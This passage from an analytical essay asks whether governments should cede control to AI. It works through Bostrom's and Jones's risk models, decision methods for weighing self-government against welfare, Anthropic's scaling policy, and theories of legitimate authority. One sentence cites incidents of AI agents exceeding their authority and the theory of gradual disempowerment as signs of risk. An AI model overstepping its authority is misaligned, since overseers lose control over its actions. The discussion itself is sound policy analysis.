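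Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures well-being and ignores most of what people want. This objection depends less on whether future people count, because many people alive today want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Häggström expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

Nobody seems to have tested that guess, but Bostrom's curve is hard to reconcile with how cautious people are. He notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Ignoring discounting, someone whose preferences followed his curve would refuse that coin toss but accept a 40% chance of death for the same prize, which most people would surely find reckless too.

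Bostrom considers people's concern for others. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That reasoning covers living relatives but not the wish that humanity should have a future at all, which counts only against taking the risk.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a step. A calculation of life expectancy cannot replace their agreement, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the odds are good.

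Another problem concerns who survives. Bostrom notes that his figure for risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. His simple model therefore treats two launches as equally good:

- Everyone faces the same 97% chance of extinction, and if they survive, they all live for centuries.
- The launch is certain to kill 97% of people, and the other 3% live for centuries.

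Hardly anyone would accept the second launch, even though it is arguably the better of the two. Its survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas the first launch would probably end humanity. Anyone who is horrified by the second launch and gives even a little weight to humanity's future therefore has reason to reject the first. Jones's model has the same feature, and Jones acknowledges that many people see a 10% chance of extinction as worse than the death of 10% of the population, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk.

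Bostrom has replied that a lottery to choose who dies may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. He has also said that the 97% figure shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. His paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The objections therefore apply mainly to people who use his numbers to argue for speed. They don't refute his point that refusing to build superintelligence also has victims, including people who would have lived to see a cure.

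### From extinction to losing control

Neither Jones nor Bostrom works out how much risk to accept if people would survive but lose control. A simple change to Jones's second model gives an answer. The arithmetic from here on extends his model and is not his own work.

Let *φ* be the share of the value of life in the richer future that people lose if they lose control. Extinction would take all of it, so *φ* would be 1. A future in which people stayed comfortable but could no longer decide anything important might have a *φ* of 0.2, or 0.02, depending on how much self-government is worth. If the chance of losing control is *p*, people can expect to lose a share *pφ* of the future's value. Jones's cutoff is the largest share they can afford to lose before the future with AI is no better than the one without it. So the exchange is worthwhile only if

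*pφ* < cutoff, or *p* < cutoff / *φ*

With a cutoff of 2% and a *φ* of 0.2, people could accept a 10% chance of losing control. The table uses Jones's exact cutoffs for an AI that raises growth to 10%:

| Share of life's value lost, *φ* | Acceptable *p*, *γ* = 3 | Acceptable *p*, *γ* = 2 | Acceptable *p*, *γ* = 3, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (extinction) | 1.9% | 4.9% | 26.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 9.8% | 53% |
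| 0.2 | 9.5% | 24.5% | Any |
| 0.05 | 38% | 98% | Any |

If people cede control to AI, however, the loss of control is certain, so *p* is 1 and *φ* itself must stay below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 2%, ceding control for faster growth makes sense only if control is worth less than 2% of everything people would value in their lives. This is the break-even value of *a* again, expressed as a share of the value of life.

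The certain loss of self-government also reduces how much other risk people can accept. Suppose the cutoff is 2% and self-government is worth 1% of life's value. People can then accept an expected loss of only about another 1%. If a cruel or incompetent AI would take away a fifth of the remaining value, they could accept about a 5% chance of getting one, half the chance they could accept if they kept self-government.

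Survey estimates of how much people value free elections give a rough idea of whether control is worth more than 2% of the value of life. Americans in the eight-country study would have needed a rise in income of about 125% of the national average to make up for losing elections. For someone on an average income, with *γ* at 2 or 3, the same formulas convert this to 6% to 9% of the value of life. That is more than Jones's cutoffs of 4.9% and 1.9%, so growth of 10% a year would not be enough to justify the loss of control. But it is far less than the cutoffs of 26.5% to 29% that apply when AI also halves the death rate, so people who could get those extra years in no other way should accept the loss.

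The comparison is crude, because the survey price has the limits already described and does not cover growth that continues for decades. Still, it suggests that people with average American incomes should not give up self-government for money alone, and that the decision would depend on whether AI under human control could deliver the same medicine.

### What poor people could gain

In these models, extra consumption improves the life of someone living on $2,000 a year much more than that of the average American, who already has most of the welfare that money can buy. Jones therefore expects people in the poorest countries to accept larger risks.

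His formula for *γ* = 2 doesn't work for them, however, because it gives life a negative value below about $5,700 a year (a seventh of average American consumption), as if people that poor would be better off dead. The formula for *γ* = 3 does the same below about $11,000. The figures that follow use log utility, which avoids the problem for anyone living on more than about $100 a year but also implies that people are more willing to take risks.

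On that basis, a year of life is worth about 3 years of consumption to someone living on $2,000, compared with 6 for the average American. The American should never switch on the AI that brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, but the poorer person should run it for 20 years. By then, their consumption would have grown to nearly $15,000 and they would have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. The two disagree even though they have the same beliefs about AI and the same attitude to risk, and they can't both get their way because any decision to run the AI applies to both of them.

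The case for ceding control should again count only the benefits beyond what AI could provide under human control. On the earlier figures, an income of $2,000 a year could rise to about $5,200 after ten years if AI spread new technology while people kept control, and to at most $12,400 if AI also ran the economy. If these incomes are assumed to last, log utility gives a risk cutoff of 18%. Ignoring what AI could do under human control would raise the cutoff to 38%.

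An 18% cutoff is still much higher than the cutoff for people in rich countries, so the economic case for ceding control is strongest for the poorest people. A poor person could reasonably give up self-government for good if it was worth less than 18% of life's value to them. If they place no intrinsic value on control, but the AI might stop helping and leave them on $2,000 a year again, they should accept any chance of that below about 48%.

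But $12,400 is an upper limit, and the acceptable risk would shrink if officials could achieve some of the extra growth by following AI's advice. Richer countries could also raise a $2,000 income by sending money, which carries no risk of extinction. The calculation would understate the danger to poor people if a failed system cut off their food or the owners of AI kept the gains.

Bostrom adds that poor people tend to have fewer years left. Populations in poor countries are younger on average, but not by enough to make up for their shorter life expectancy. He thinks a policy that gives extra weight to people who are badly off should therefore favour an earlier launch. That argument has force for someone who is ill and has no access to treatment, but less if the obstacle is the price of a drug that already exists.

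### What a year or two costs

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, which might give the world an extra year or two. Bostrom's main argument against delay is that many people would die while waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Even if new treatments took a decade to reach patients after an AI launch, delaying the launch by a year would delay each treatment by a year.

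Bostrom's basic timing model gives the improvement in safety that would justify this. The table shows how far the risk of extinction would have to fall during a delay for people alive today to come out ahead, using his 1,400-year lives and no discounting:

| Risk if launched now | Must fall below, after one year | Must fall below, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
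| 50% | 48.8% | 47.6% |

If the risk is 20%, a two-year delay is justified only if research in that time removes about a fifth of it, which seems possible if developers use the time well. If the risk is only 5%, the research must remove nearly all of it. So even on Bostrom's assumptions, people have good reason to want the delay if they think AI is very dangerous, but not if they think it is fairly safe.

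People lose far less from a delay in Jones's model, where they have less to gain from AI. Suppose *γ* is 2 and the risk of extinction is 2%. If AI brings only faster growth, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 1.8%. If AI also halves the death rate, the delay has to lower the risk to about 1.4% to be worthwhile.

Bostrom mentions Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's basic model, which allows for safety research during a pause and for growth from sources other than AI. The other growth alone shortens the time for which it is best to run AI, because people who are getting richer anyway have less reason to take the risk. In a case close to log utility, with 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, 2% yearly growth without AI cuts that time from 37 years to 15.

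Houlden then calculated how long society should pause if each year of research lowered the yearly risk by about a tenth. His first results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, but only where extra consumption kept much of its value or people cared a lot about the future. In August 2025 he reported that his code had wrongly settled on pauses that were better than slightly longer or shorter ones but not the best overall. After he corrected this, pausing was worthwhile in more cases. The original results therefore should not count as evidence that a cautious society has nothing to gain from waiting.

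A pause can also fail to make AI safer. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, and that faster chips might pile up during the pause and make progress more sudden afterwards. People might also find a reason to extend the pause every year until it became permanent. He considers it less risky for the leading developer to use part of its lead to work on safety, because its rivals would soon catch up and the pause would end by itself. But developers' leads are short, so such a pause might last a few months rather than Amodei's year or two.

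Slowing down AI development is different from waiting to cede control. Slower development may delay every benefit, including medicines that people could have had while staying in charge. A government that keeps control of its welfare system for two more years delays only the extra benefit of ceding it, because it can use AI under human control in the meantime. The 62 million deaths a year would be a reason to cede control sooner only if saving those people required AI that nobody could overrule.

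## How can the comparison be carried out in practice?

A government deciding about an AI system can use four methods. Cost-benefit analysis converts every effect into money. Multi-criteria analysis scores the options on several criteria and weights the scores. Robust decision making tests the options against many possible futures. Fixed limits rule out some options regardless of their benefits. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed how such methods from established risk standards carry over to the most capable AI systems. They write that the suitability of the usual techniques for choosing between options is "largely untested" in this field.

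Used together, these methods can show how much a decision depends on the value placed on self-government, though none of them can determine that value. A sensible order is to remove the options that break a fixed limit, test how the rest would perform in different possible futures, and then weigh those that remain.

### Putting a price on each effect

In a cost-benefit analysis, the analyst lists how an option would change things compared with a baseline and puts a price on each change. The analyst then weights uncertain effects by their probability, usually gives less weight to effects further in the future, and adds everything up.

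This works well for small decisions that people can reverse. Suppose a welfare ministry wants to stop approving every cash transfer by hand and check a random sample instead. The change would save $6 million a year in staff time, and families would get their money two months sooner, which is worth $9 million to them. The ministry would also miss more mistakes, costing wrongly excluded families $4 million. The net gain is $11 million a year. Within a year the ministry could check most of these figures against its own records and return to the old system if they were wrong.

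Now suppose that ceding control altogether would save a further $20 million a year, but that a permanent failure would cost the country $50 billion. If the yearly chance of failure is 0.01%, the expected loss is $5 million a year and ceding control looks worthwhile. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $50 million a year, which is more than the saving. The ministry could not tell which case applies, because it would need about 3,000 trouble-free years of evidence to be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.1%.

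Ziosi and colleagues note that the lack of historical data makes loss of control hard to measure. They consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and add that it works badly for public goods and unquantifiable harms. Losing collective self-government would be one such harm.

The choice of baseline can also distort the result. AI developers often report "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with something that already exists, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each model is only slightly riskier than the last, each one can pass while the total risk keeps growing. A ministry could lose control in the same way if it compared each year's payment system only with the previous year's. To avoid this, it could also compare every new version with the system that parliament first approved.

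### Scoring the options

Multi-criteria analysis keeps the effects separate for longer. The analyst scores each option from 0 to 100 on each criterion, multiplies the scores by weights that add up to 1, and sums the results. The scores below are illustrative and concern a national cash-transfer programme. Under "Advice", officials approve every payment.

| Option | Poverty reduction | Protection against failure | Self-government |
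|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 50 | 90 | 95 |
| Bounded delegation | 85 | 75 | 70 |
| Ceded control | 100 | 20 | 10 |

People can only argue about such scores if they know what each one means. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores countries' AI policies against "ordered anchors", descriptions of what earns each score, and ties every score to the legal provision that supports it. For self-government, a score of 95 might mean that parliament can change any payment rule within a month, while a score of 10 might mean that citizens can complain about the rules but nobody can change them. The ministry should score self-government as if the system would never go wrong, to avoid counting failures twice.

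Every option here beats each of the others on at least one criterion, so the scores alone do not pick a winner. If poverty reduction gets a weight of 0.5, protection 0.3 and self-government 0.2, bounded delegation scores 0.5 × 85 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.2 × 70 = 79. Other weights give other winners:

| Weights for poverty, protection and self-government | Advice | Bounded delegation | Ceded control |
|---|---|---|---|
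| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 71 | **79** | 58 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | **84** | 75 | 32 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 58.5 | 82.5 | **83** |

The analyst can check how much the result depends on the weights by finding the weights at which the top-ranked option changes. If protection and self-government get equal weights, advice ranks first when the weight on poverty is below about 0.36, and ceded control ranks first when it is above about 0.79. Bounded delegation ranks first between those values, so people with quite different priorities could agree on it.

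Ceded control's half-point lead in the bottom row is also too small to be meaningful, since lowering its poverty reduction score from 100 to 99 would put it behind. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

Adding up weighted scores lets a very good result on one criterion make up for a terrible one on another. People who reject this trade-off for self-government, perhaps because they think it can't be measured on the same scale as income, can set a minimum self-government score. A minimum of 30 rules out ceded control under all three sets of weights, and bounded delegation then has the highest remaining score in the bottom row.

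### What a weight means

Suppose an official says poverty matters four times as much as self-government. That statement has no clear meaning until she knows how much of each is at stake. Nearly everyone thinks ending hunger matters more than the wording of a regulation, but few would give up elections to feed one more household.

*Swing weighting* deals with this by basing the weights on particular changes in score. The official imagines an option with the worst score in the table on every criterion: 50 for poverty reduction, 20 for protection and 10 for self-government. She then chooses which score she would first raise to the best in the table. If she chooses poverty reduction, the swing from 50 to 100 gets 100 points, and she rates the other swings against it. She might give 80 points to raising protection from 20 to 90 and 60 to raising self-government from 10 to 95. Dividing each swing's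 points by the total of 240 gives weights of about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25.

These weights apply to scales on which the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100, so the original scores have to be converted. Bounded delegation's 85 for poverty reduction becomes 70, because 85 is 70% of the way from the worst option's 50 to the best option's 100. With her weights and the converted scores, bounded delegation scores 73 overall, advice 58 and ceded control 42.

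Using the old weights on the new scales would be a mistake. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, ceded control scored half a point higher than bounded delegation on the original scales. With the same weights on the new scales, it leads by nine points, 80 to 71, even though the options have not changed. To express the original judgement on the new scales, the weights would have to be 0.72, 0.13 and 0.15. So if a minister asks the public to rank "poverty", "safety" and "democracy" by importance without describing the changes on offer, the resulting weights will not fit any particular scale.

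### A simulation with changing weights

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) show how much weights can matter in AI policy. They looked for ways to reduce three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested actions, such as requiring news publishers to be open about their use of AI. The 31 suggestions for reducing political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways.

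The researchers scored each combination of actions on how much harm it would prevent, what it would cost and how much the public supported it. To estimate the harm, a language model rewrote short stories about the future as if the actions were in force, and a model tuned to match human ratings scored how severe and widespread the remaining harm was. The researchers, who included experts in law and journalism, estimated the costs. A computer search then repeatedly kept high-scoring combinations, mixed them and made small random changes until it stopped finding better ones.

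| Weights for harm, cost and public support | Average number of actions recommended | Fall in severity, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

A government that cared only about preventing harm would get about eleven actions, while one that weighted everything equally would usually get just one. That action achieved nearly three-quarters of the largest fall in severity, though this figure comes from a model's estimate of how people would perceive the harm, not from a measurement of the harm itself.

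The way the researchers combined the numbers also affected the results. They added up the costs of all the actions but averaged public support, so each extra action raised the cost without necessarily raising support. This favours short lists of actions unless preventing harm is the only criterion. An analyst who wants to be open about value judgements has to publish the formula as well as the weights.

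When the search gave no weight to cost, it sometimes recommended actions that the experts considered impossible, such as banning the use of AI to misrepresent facts, which would conflict with free speech. Barnett and colleagues advise excluding such actions from the start instead of giving them a high cost that other advantages could outweigh. The minimum score for self-government likewise excludes options that fall below it, whatever their other advantages.

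They also want AI simulations to support decision-makers and never replace them. The raters in their earlier work agreed very little with each other, so a model that imitates the average rating leaves out much of their disagreement. A government could also hardly rely on an AI's ratings to decide whether it was safe to cede control to AI.

### Testing options against different futures

Robust decision making suits cases where experts cannot agree on probabilities. The analyst describes many plausible futures, calculates how each option would do in each, and looks for an option that does acceptably well across the whole range. Planners use this method for climate and disaster risks. Real studies may run thousands of futures, but four are enough to show how it works. The values are again invented, and the loss if ceded control fails is 300, as before.

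| Future | Advice | Bounded delegation | Ceded control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI works well, government is honest | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| AI works well, ministers divert the money | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| AI fails, backup system works | 60 | 55 | −300 |
| AI fails, backup system has closed | 60 | −200 | −300 |

One way to compare the options is by *regret*, which is how much worse an option's outcome is than the best available in the same future. If ministers divert the money, advice leaves people with 10 when ceded control would have given them 100, so its regret is 90, the highest it reaches in any future. The highest regret is 260 for bounded delegation, in the future without a backup, and 360 for ceded control. Someone who wants to keep the worst regret as small as possible would therefore choose advice.

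But analysts can use what they learn to improve an option and test it again. Bounded delegation does badly only when the backup has closed. Suppose the ministry pays 5 for a yearly exercise that keeps the backup working. Bounded delegation then scores 80, 15, 50 and 50, and its largest regret drops to 85, slightly below the figure for advice. Ceding control would do better only if the loss from failure were less than 25 instead of 300.

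The method needs no probabilities, but people can still influence the result by choosing which futures to include. Leaving out the corrupt ministers makes human control look better, for example, and a single absurdly unlikely disaster may determine the whole result if it is included. The analyst therefore has to explain why each future is plausible enough to include.

### Limits that no benefit can buy off

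Industries where accidents can kill people often start by setting a maximum risk. In examples from Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to one in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator must make the risk as low as is "reasonably practicable". Benefits and costs matter in that range, but above the upper limit no amount of cheap electricity can justify running the plant.

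The earlier carbon-tax example allowed a yearly risk of about one in 800 that an AI system would permanently stop serving people. That is more than 12 times the upper limit for a British nuclear plant, and the possible loss is far greater.

A fixed limit makes most sense when the harm is irreversible and nothing could properly compensate for it. A government in a hurry would also find it harder to justify exceeding a fixed limit. Some rules do allow compensation, such as the "globally at least equivalent" principle, which lets a company accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. A ministry using that principle could accept a risk to self-government in exchange for saving lives from hunger, which a fixed limit on the loss of self-government would forbid.

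Officials cannot enforce a limit on a risk they cannot measure, so for AI they need to limit something they can observe. For example, a parliament could require the yearly shutdown exercise by law and ban any system whose shutdown delays payments by more than a week. Companies may still design their systems to only just meet the limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to add a safety margin, because tests may miss abilities and safeguards may fail. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often leave this margin out.

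### How AI developers weigh benefits

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company has to add safeguards or hold it back. Ziosi and colleagues found that the 2025 frameworks weighed benefits only to a limited extent. Meta assessed benefits alongside risks, and Anthropic weighed the two when it defined its standards for releasing models.

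Anthropic has since moved further towards weighing benefits against risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes regular Risk Reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) requires each report to include a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether the benefits justify the risks and why.

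The company's reason is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The policy therefore lets Anthropic argue that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose. When that argument plays a major part in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Something like the old limit remains in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it promises to delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk from their own, Anthropic promises to delay until its safeguards are at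 least as good as theirs.

The changes Anthropic (2026) lists for versions 3.2 and 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy concern outside review, biological and chemical weapons, and the timing of updates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a section on the contents of Risk Reports.

These rules are a weak model for deciding whether to cede control. The policy prescribes no method for comparing risks with benefits, and the company that judges the benefits also earns money from the models. It covers catastrophic risks such as threats to human existence, so a country's gradual loss of self-government might be left out of the comparison. Still, a published explanation gives outsiders something to criticise, and a ministry that wanted to let AI handle its payments should have to publish at least that.

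### Dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering raises a similar problem. It would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example by using aircraft to release sulphate particles high in the atmosphere. It could help many people, would affect everyone and might be hard to stop. Climate researchers often weigh the risks of doing it against the risks of living with the extra warming.

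*Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* (Harding, Vecchi and colleagues, 2024) makes such a comparison for deaths. It uses two climate models to estimate the effect of cooling the world by 1°C in 2080, assuming it would otherwise be 2.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. By this estimate, over 400,000 fewer people a year would die from heat or cold. That is more than ten times the number who would die because the particles used for geoengineering pollute the air and damage the ozone layer. Most of the benefit would go to hot, poor regions, while deaths would rise in some cooler, richer ones.

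On this evidence, refusing to use geoengineering could also lead to many deaths, mostly among people who did little to cause climate change. But comparing deaths from temperature, pollution and ozone loss cannot settle whether to go ahead. The comparison leaves out wars over who controls the global temperature and the danger that governments would do less to cut emissions. It also leaves out the danger of stopping the programme suddenly, which would bring back the warming it had offset within a decade or two, much faster than people could adapt. The more warming the programme offset, the more dangerous stopping would become, just as switching off an AI system does more harm when there are no longer backups to take over its work.

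In the same month, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on using solar geoengineering across the European Union, with the evidence reviewed every five to ten years. They did not have to dispute the estimate of lives saved to recommend this, because they also had to consider how uncertain the side effects were and who would govern the technology. Such a moratorium is a fixed limit that people can lift when they know more.

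A government considering ceding control to AI could copy both steps. It could estimate how many people would suffer under each option, including keeping people in charge, and treat the estimate as one part of the decision. But it would have less evidence, because no country has ever ceded control to AI, whereas scientists have learned from large volcanic eruptions how particles cool the planet.

### Precaution against cost-benefit analysis

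The *precautionary principle* can guide decisions when nobody knows the probabilities. In the version governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the principle obliges countries to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction.

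Lawyers disagree about how much the precautionary principle demands. On a weak reading, it allows governments to restrict an activity before the evidence is conclusive, and on a stronger one it requires them to act. The most demanding reading also reverses the burden of proof, so developers must show that a product is safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues favour this for AI because developers know the most about their own systems. They concede that it lacks sufficient international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

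Under the strongest reading, people would keep control over AI until someone proves that giving it up is safe. They could end up keeping it forever, because no one can run a realistic trial.

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis object that precaution ignores the harm done by waiting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because every option carries risk. If a government refuses an AI system that would feed more children, some of those children may die, which is also an irreversible harm. During climate negotiations in 1991, an ambassador speaking for small island states explained why they could not wait for conclusive evidence of global warming: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." A family too poor to buy food could make the same objection to waiting for proof that AI is safe.

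This objection is strong when the only alternative to ceding control is doing nothing, but much weaker when people can use AI and stay in charge. In the scoring example, bounded delegation achieved 85 of the 100 points available for poverty reduction, so a precautionary government would give up only 15. Those 15 points could still represent thousands of hungry families, and precaution includes no method for deciding when that number is too large.

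The two approaches often agree. In the first numerical example, a 10% chance of failure was enough to make ceding control the worse choice under ordinary expected-value arithmetic. They differ when nobody has a figure for the probability of failure. An economist doing a cost-benefit analysis has to choose one, and may in effect choose zero by leaving the danger out. A precautionary regulator can act without the figure but must still decide which dangers are credible. An international tribunal on the law of the sea has asked for "plausible indications of potential risks". For ceding control, the theory of gradual disempowerment and the incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority arguably meet that standard, though they do not show that disaster is likely.

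A government could reasonably apply precaution to the part of the decision it cannot undo and cost-benefit analysis to the rest. It would refuse to give up the power to switch the system off, and compare costs and benefits to decide how many payments the system should make by itself.

### Do numbers hide value judgements?

A weight of 0.1 for self-government is somebody's opinion, but it can look like a research finding. A minister who announces that ceding control "scored highest" does not have to defend that opinion, and most voters will never see the spreadsheet that contains the weight.

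Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, reply that no method is free of values, so what matters is whether people can see and challenge them. A critic who thinks 0.1 is too low can change it to 0.2 and see whether the result holds, which she cannot do with a speech claiming that the benefits "clearly" outweigh the risks.

This reply is convincing if the ministry publishes its scores, weights and formula. Even then, critics may overlook a missing criterion. For example, the tool that Carvão and colleagues built rates AI policies on safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy, but not on poverty or climate. Carvão and colleagues are open about this choice, but someone who saw only the finished charts might not think to ask about the missing criteria.

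In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) proposes a structured discussion without scores. He thinks AI policy is too uncertain and disputed for a purely technical method, and that current rules focus on risks and neglect benefits. Participants ask how an AI system would affect freedom in two senses. *Freedom as capability* covers what enables a person to act, such as health and education. *Freedom as opportunity* covers the options and obstacles in the world around them, such as available jobs and fair institutions.

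The discussion has three stages. First, policymakers agree on the rules with representatives of the other groups taking part, including what to do if they cannot reach consensus. Officials, affected people, independent experts and developers then rate the system's effect on each area of life, from "clearly constrains" through "mixed" to "clearly enables", and record the arguments. Finally, the decision-makers apply the agreed rules and publish their reasons and any remaining disagreements. Fourie intends this process to complement risk assessments.

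Under ceded control, the cash-transfer programme would probably get "clearly enables" for food and schooling and "clearly constrains" for people's influence over their institutions. The second judgement would stay visible because the ratings are not combined into a total. But if the participants had to choose, each would still have to decide which judgement matters more. They would be using weights without writing them down, and a majority vote would combine those weights without anyone knowing what they were.

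Combining the two approaches can correct the faults of each. A ministry could use discussion to choose the criteria, describe what each score means and decide whether to set a minimum for self-government. Participants could then make their swing judgements separately, and the ministry could publish which option wins under each person's weights and under the average weights. If the same option wins for most participants, their disagreement about values hardly affects this decision. If they split, more research on the AI system may not resolve the disagreement, and the ministry will need a fair way to decide whose judgement counts.

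## Who could legitimately agree to the exchange?

Someone who sells your house without your permission for twice its value and gives you all the money has made you richer, but had no right to sell it. Similarly, a government might be right that ceding control to AI would benefit people and still not be entitled to do it on their behalf. Those people include those who voted against it, foreigners who had no vote and everyone born afterwards.

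### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

Joseph Raz gave an account of authority that an AI might satisfy. On his *service conception*, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by using their own judgement. For instance, farmers along a river all have reason not to drain it, but none of them can work out a fair share alone. A water board that sets good quotas helps each farmer do what he already had reason to do. If an AI system set better quotas than the board, it would, on this account, have a better claim to the farmers' obedience.

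Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers the most promising route to legitimate AI authority to be one where people judge the authority by its record, as they do with central banks, without needing to understand how it reasons. But judging gets harder as AI gets further ahead of people. A system that ran a whole economy would change so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It could also predict and influence the statistics people used to judge it. Even if the system was honest, perhaps only it could tell whether "households above the poverty line" still measured what people cared about.

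That problem is much smaller for narrow tasks. A family knows, for example, whether its payment arrived. Raz's account also gives reasons not to make the arrangement permanent. An AI that began deciding badly would lose its authority, as a water board does when it starts setting bad quotas, but if people had ceded control to the AI, it would keep its power. Raz also made an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves even if someone else would decide better. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example, and many people would add choosing their laws.

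Rost also draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone may give orders because she knows best. A dietitian may know what you should eat but has no authority to forbid you dessert. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, but required warnings about its limitations. On Rost's reading, judges could use the program to inform a sentence but not to determine it.

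### Reasons that citizens can assess

Rawls thought political power was legitimate only if its holders could justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Rost distinguishes two ways an AI could fail to meet this standard. Its reasoning may be *opaque* because people lack the tools to read it or, as with COMPAS, because a company keeps it secret. Better tools or disclosure laws could fix this. Its reasoning may also be *incomprehensible*, meaning that no human could follow it even with full access. This is harder to fix, since a superhuman system may be worth having precisely because it thinks in ways people cannot. Restricting it to reasons that people can follow would reduce *B*, the benefit of ceding control.

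A critic might object that an AI ruler was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely meet the standard for accountability. This answers the charge that the standards are biased against experts in general, but it won't persuade someone who thinks only results matter. That person still has to explain how people would notice if the results turned bad.

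An AI might instead claim to carry out people's own wishes. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a computer called Multivac interviews one voter a year and then decides who should govern. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, ask why a sophisticated version of this would not be more democratic than voting. Part of their answer is that "what the people want" often has no single meaning. They give an example with seven voters and three options, which could be ways of spending an aid budget:

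| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cash transfers | Clinics | Solar power |
| 2 | Clinics | Solar power | Cash transfers |
| 1 | Solar power | Clinics | Cash transfers |

More of the seven people rank cash transfers first than any other option. But if a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, clinics win by 9 points to 8. The winner depends on the rule for combining preferences, and a machine would still need such a rule even if it knew all seven people's preferences perfectly.

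Voters can see that each ballot counts once, but Revel and Pénigaud argue that nobody can check whether a language model has given everyone's views equal weight. They add that a model cannot be held accountable for its decisions as an official can. They also fear that people would defer blindly to a system they believed to be superintelligent, since few would feel qualified to contradict it. They would use AI to show citizens what others think, but they call using it to make binding decisions "profoundly disempowering". Some of their objections concern the unreliable explanations of today's chatbots and may not apply to later systems, but the contrast with voting would apply to any system.

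### Can people vote away their vote?

Politicians get their right to give orders from elections, so perhaps voters could give an AI the same right. John Stuart Mill considered a personal version of this exchange in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought adults should be free to run their own lives, even badly, but not to sell themselves into slavery. Others should respect a person's choices because freedom is valuable, and that reason no longer applies when the choice ends the person's freedom. Mill thought almost every agreement that isn't about money should allow some way out.

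People who ceded control to AI might give up less than Mill's slave, because they could still choose their work, friends and religion. In that respect his argument applies to them only weakly. But a man who sells himself gives up only his own freedom, whereas if 60% of voters chose to cede control, the other 40% would lose their self-government without having agreed to it. Democracies ask the losing side to accept a result partly because it can try again at the next election, but no later election could reverse this decision.

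One democracy did give up self-government to escape financial ruin. In 1933 the parliament of Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion close to bankruptcy, agreed to let Britain appoint a commission to run the country. Britain promised to restore self-government once Newfoundland could support itself, and in 1948 Newfoundlanders voted to join Canada. Mill's objection has much less force here, because they had a way to regain their vote. But for 15 years they had to rely on Britain to keep its word.

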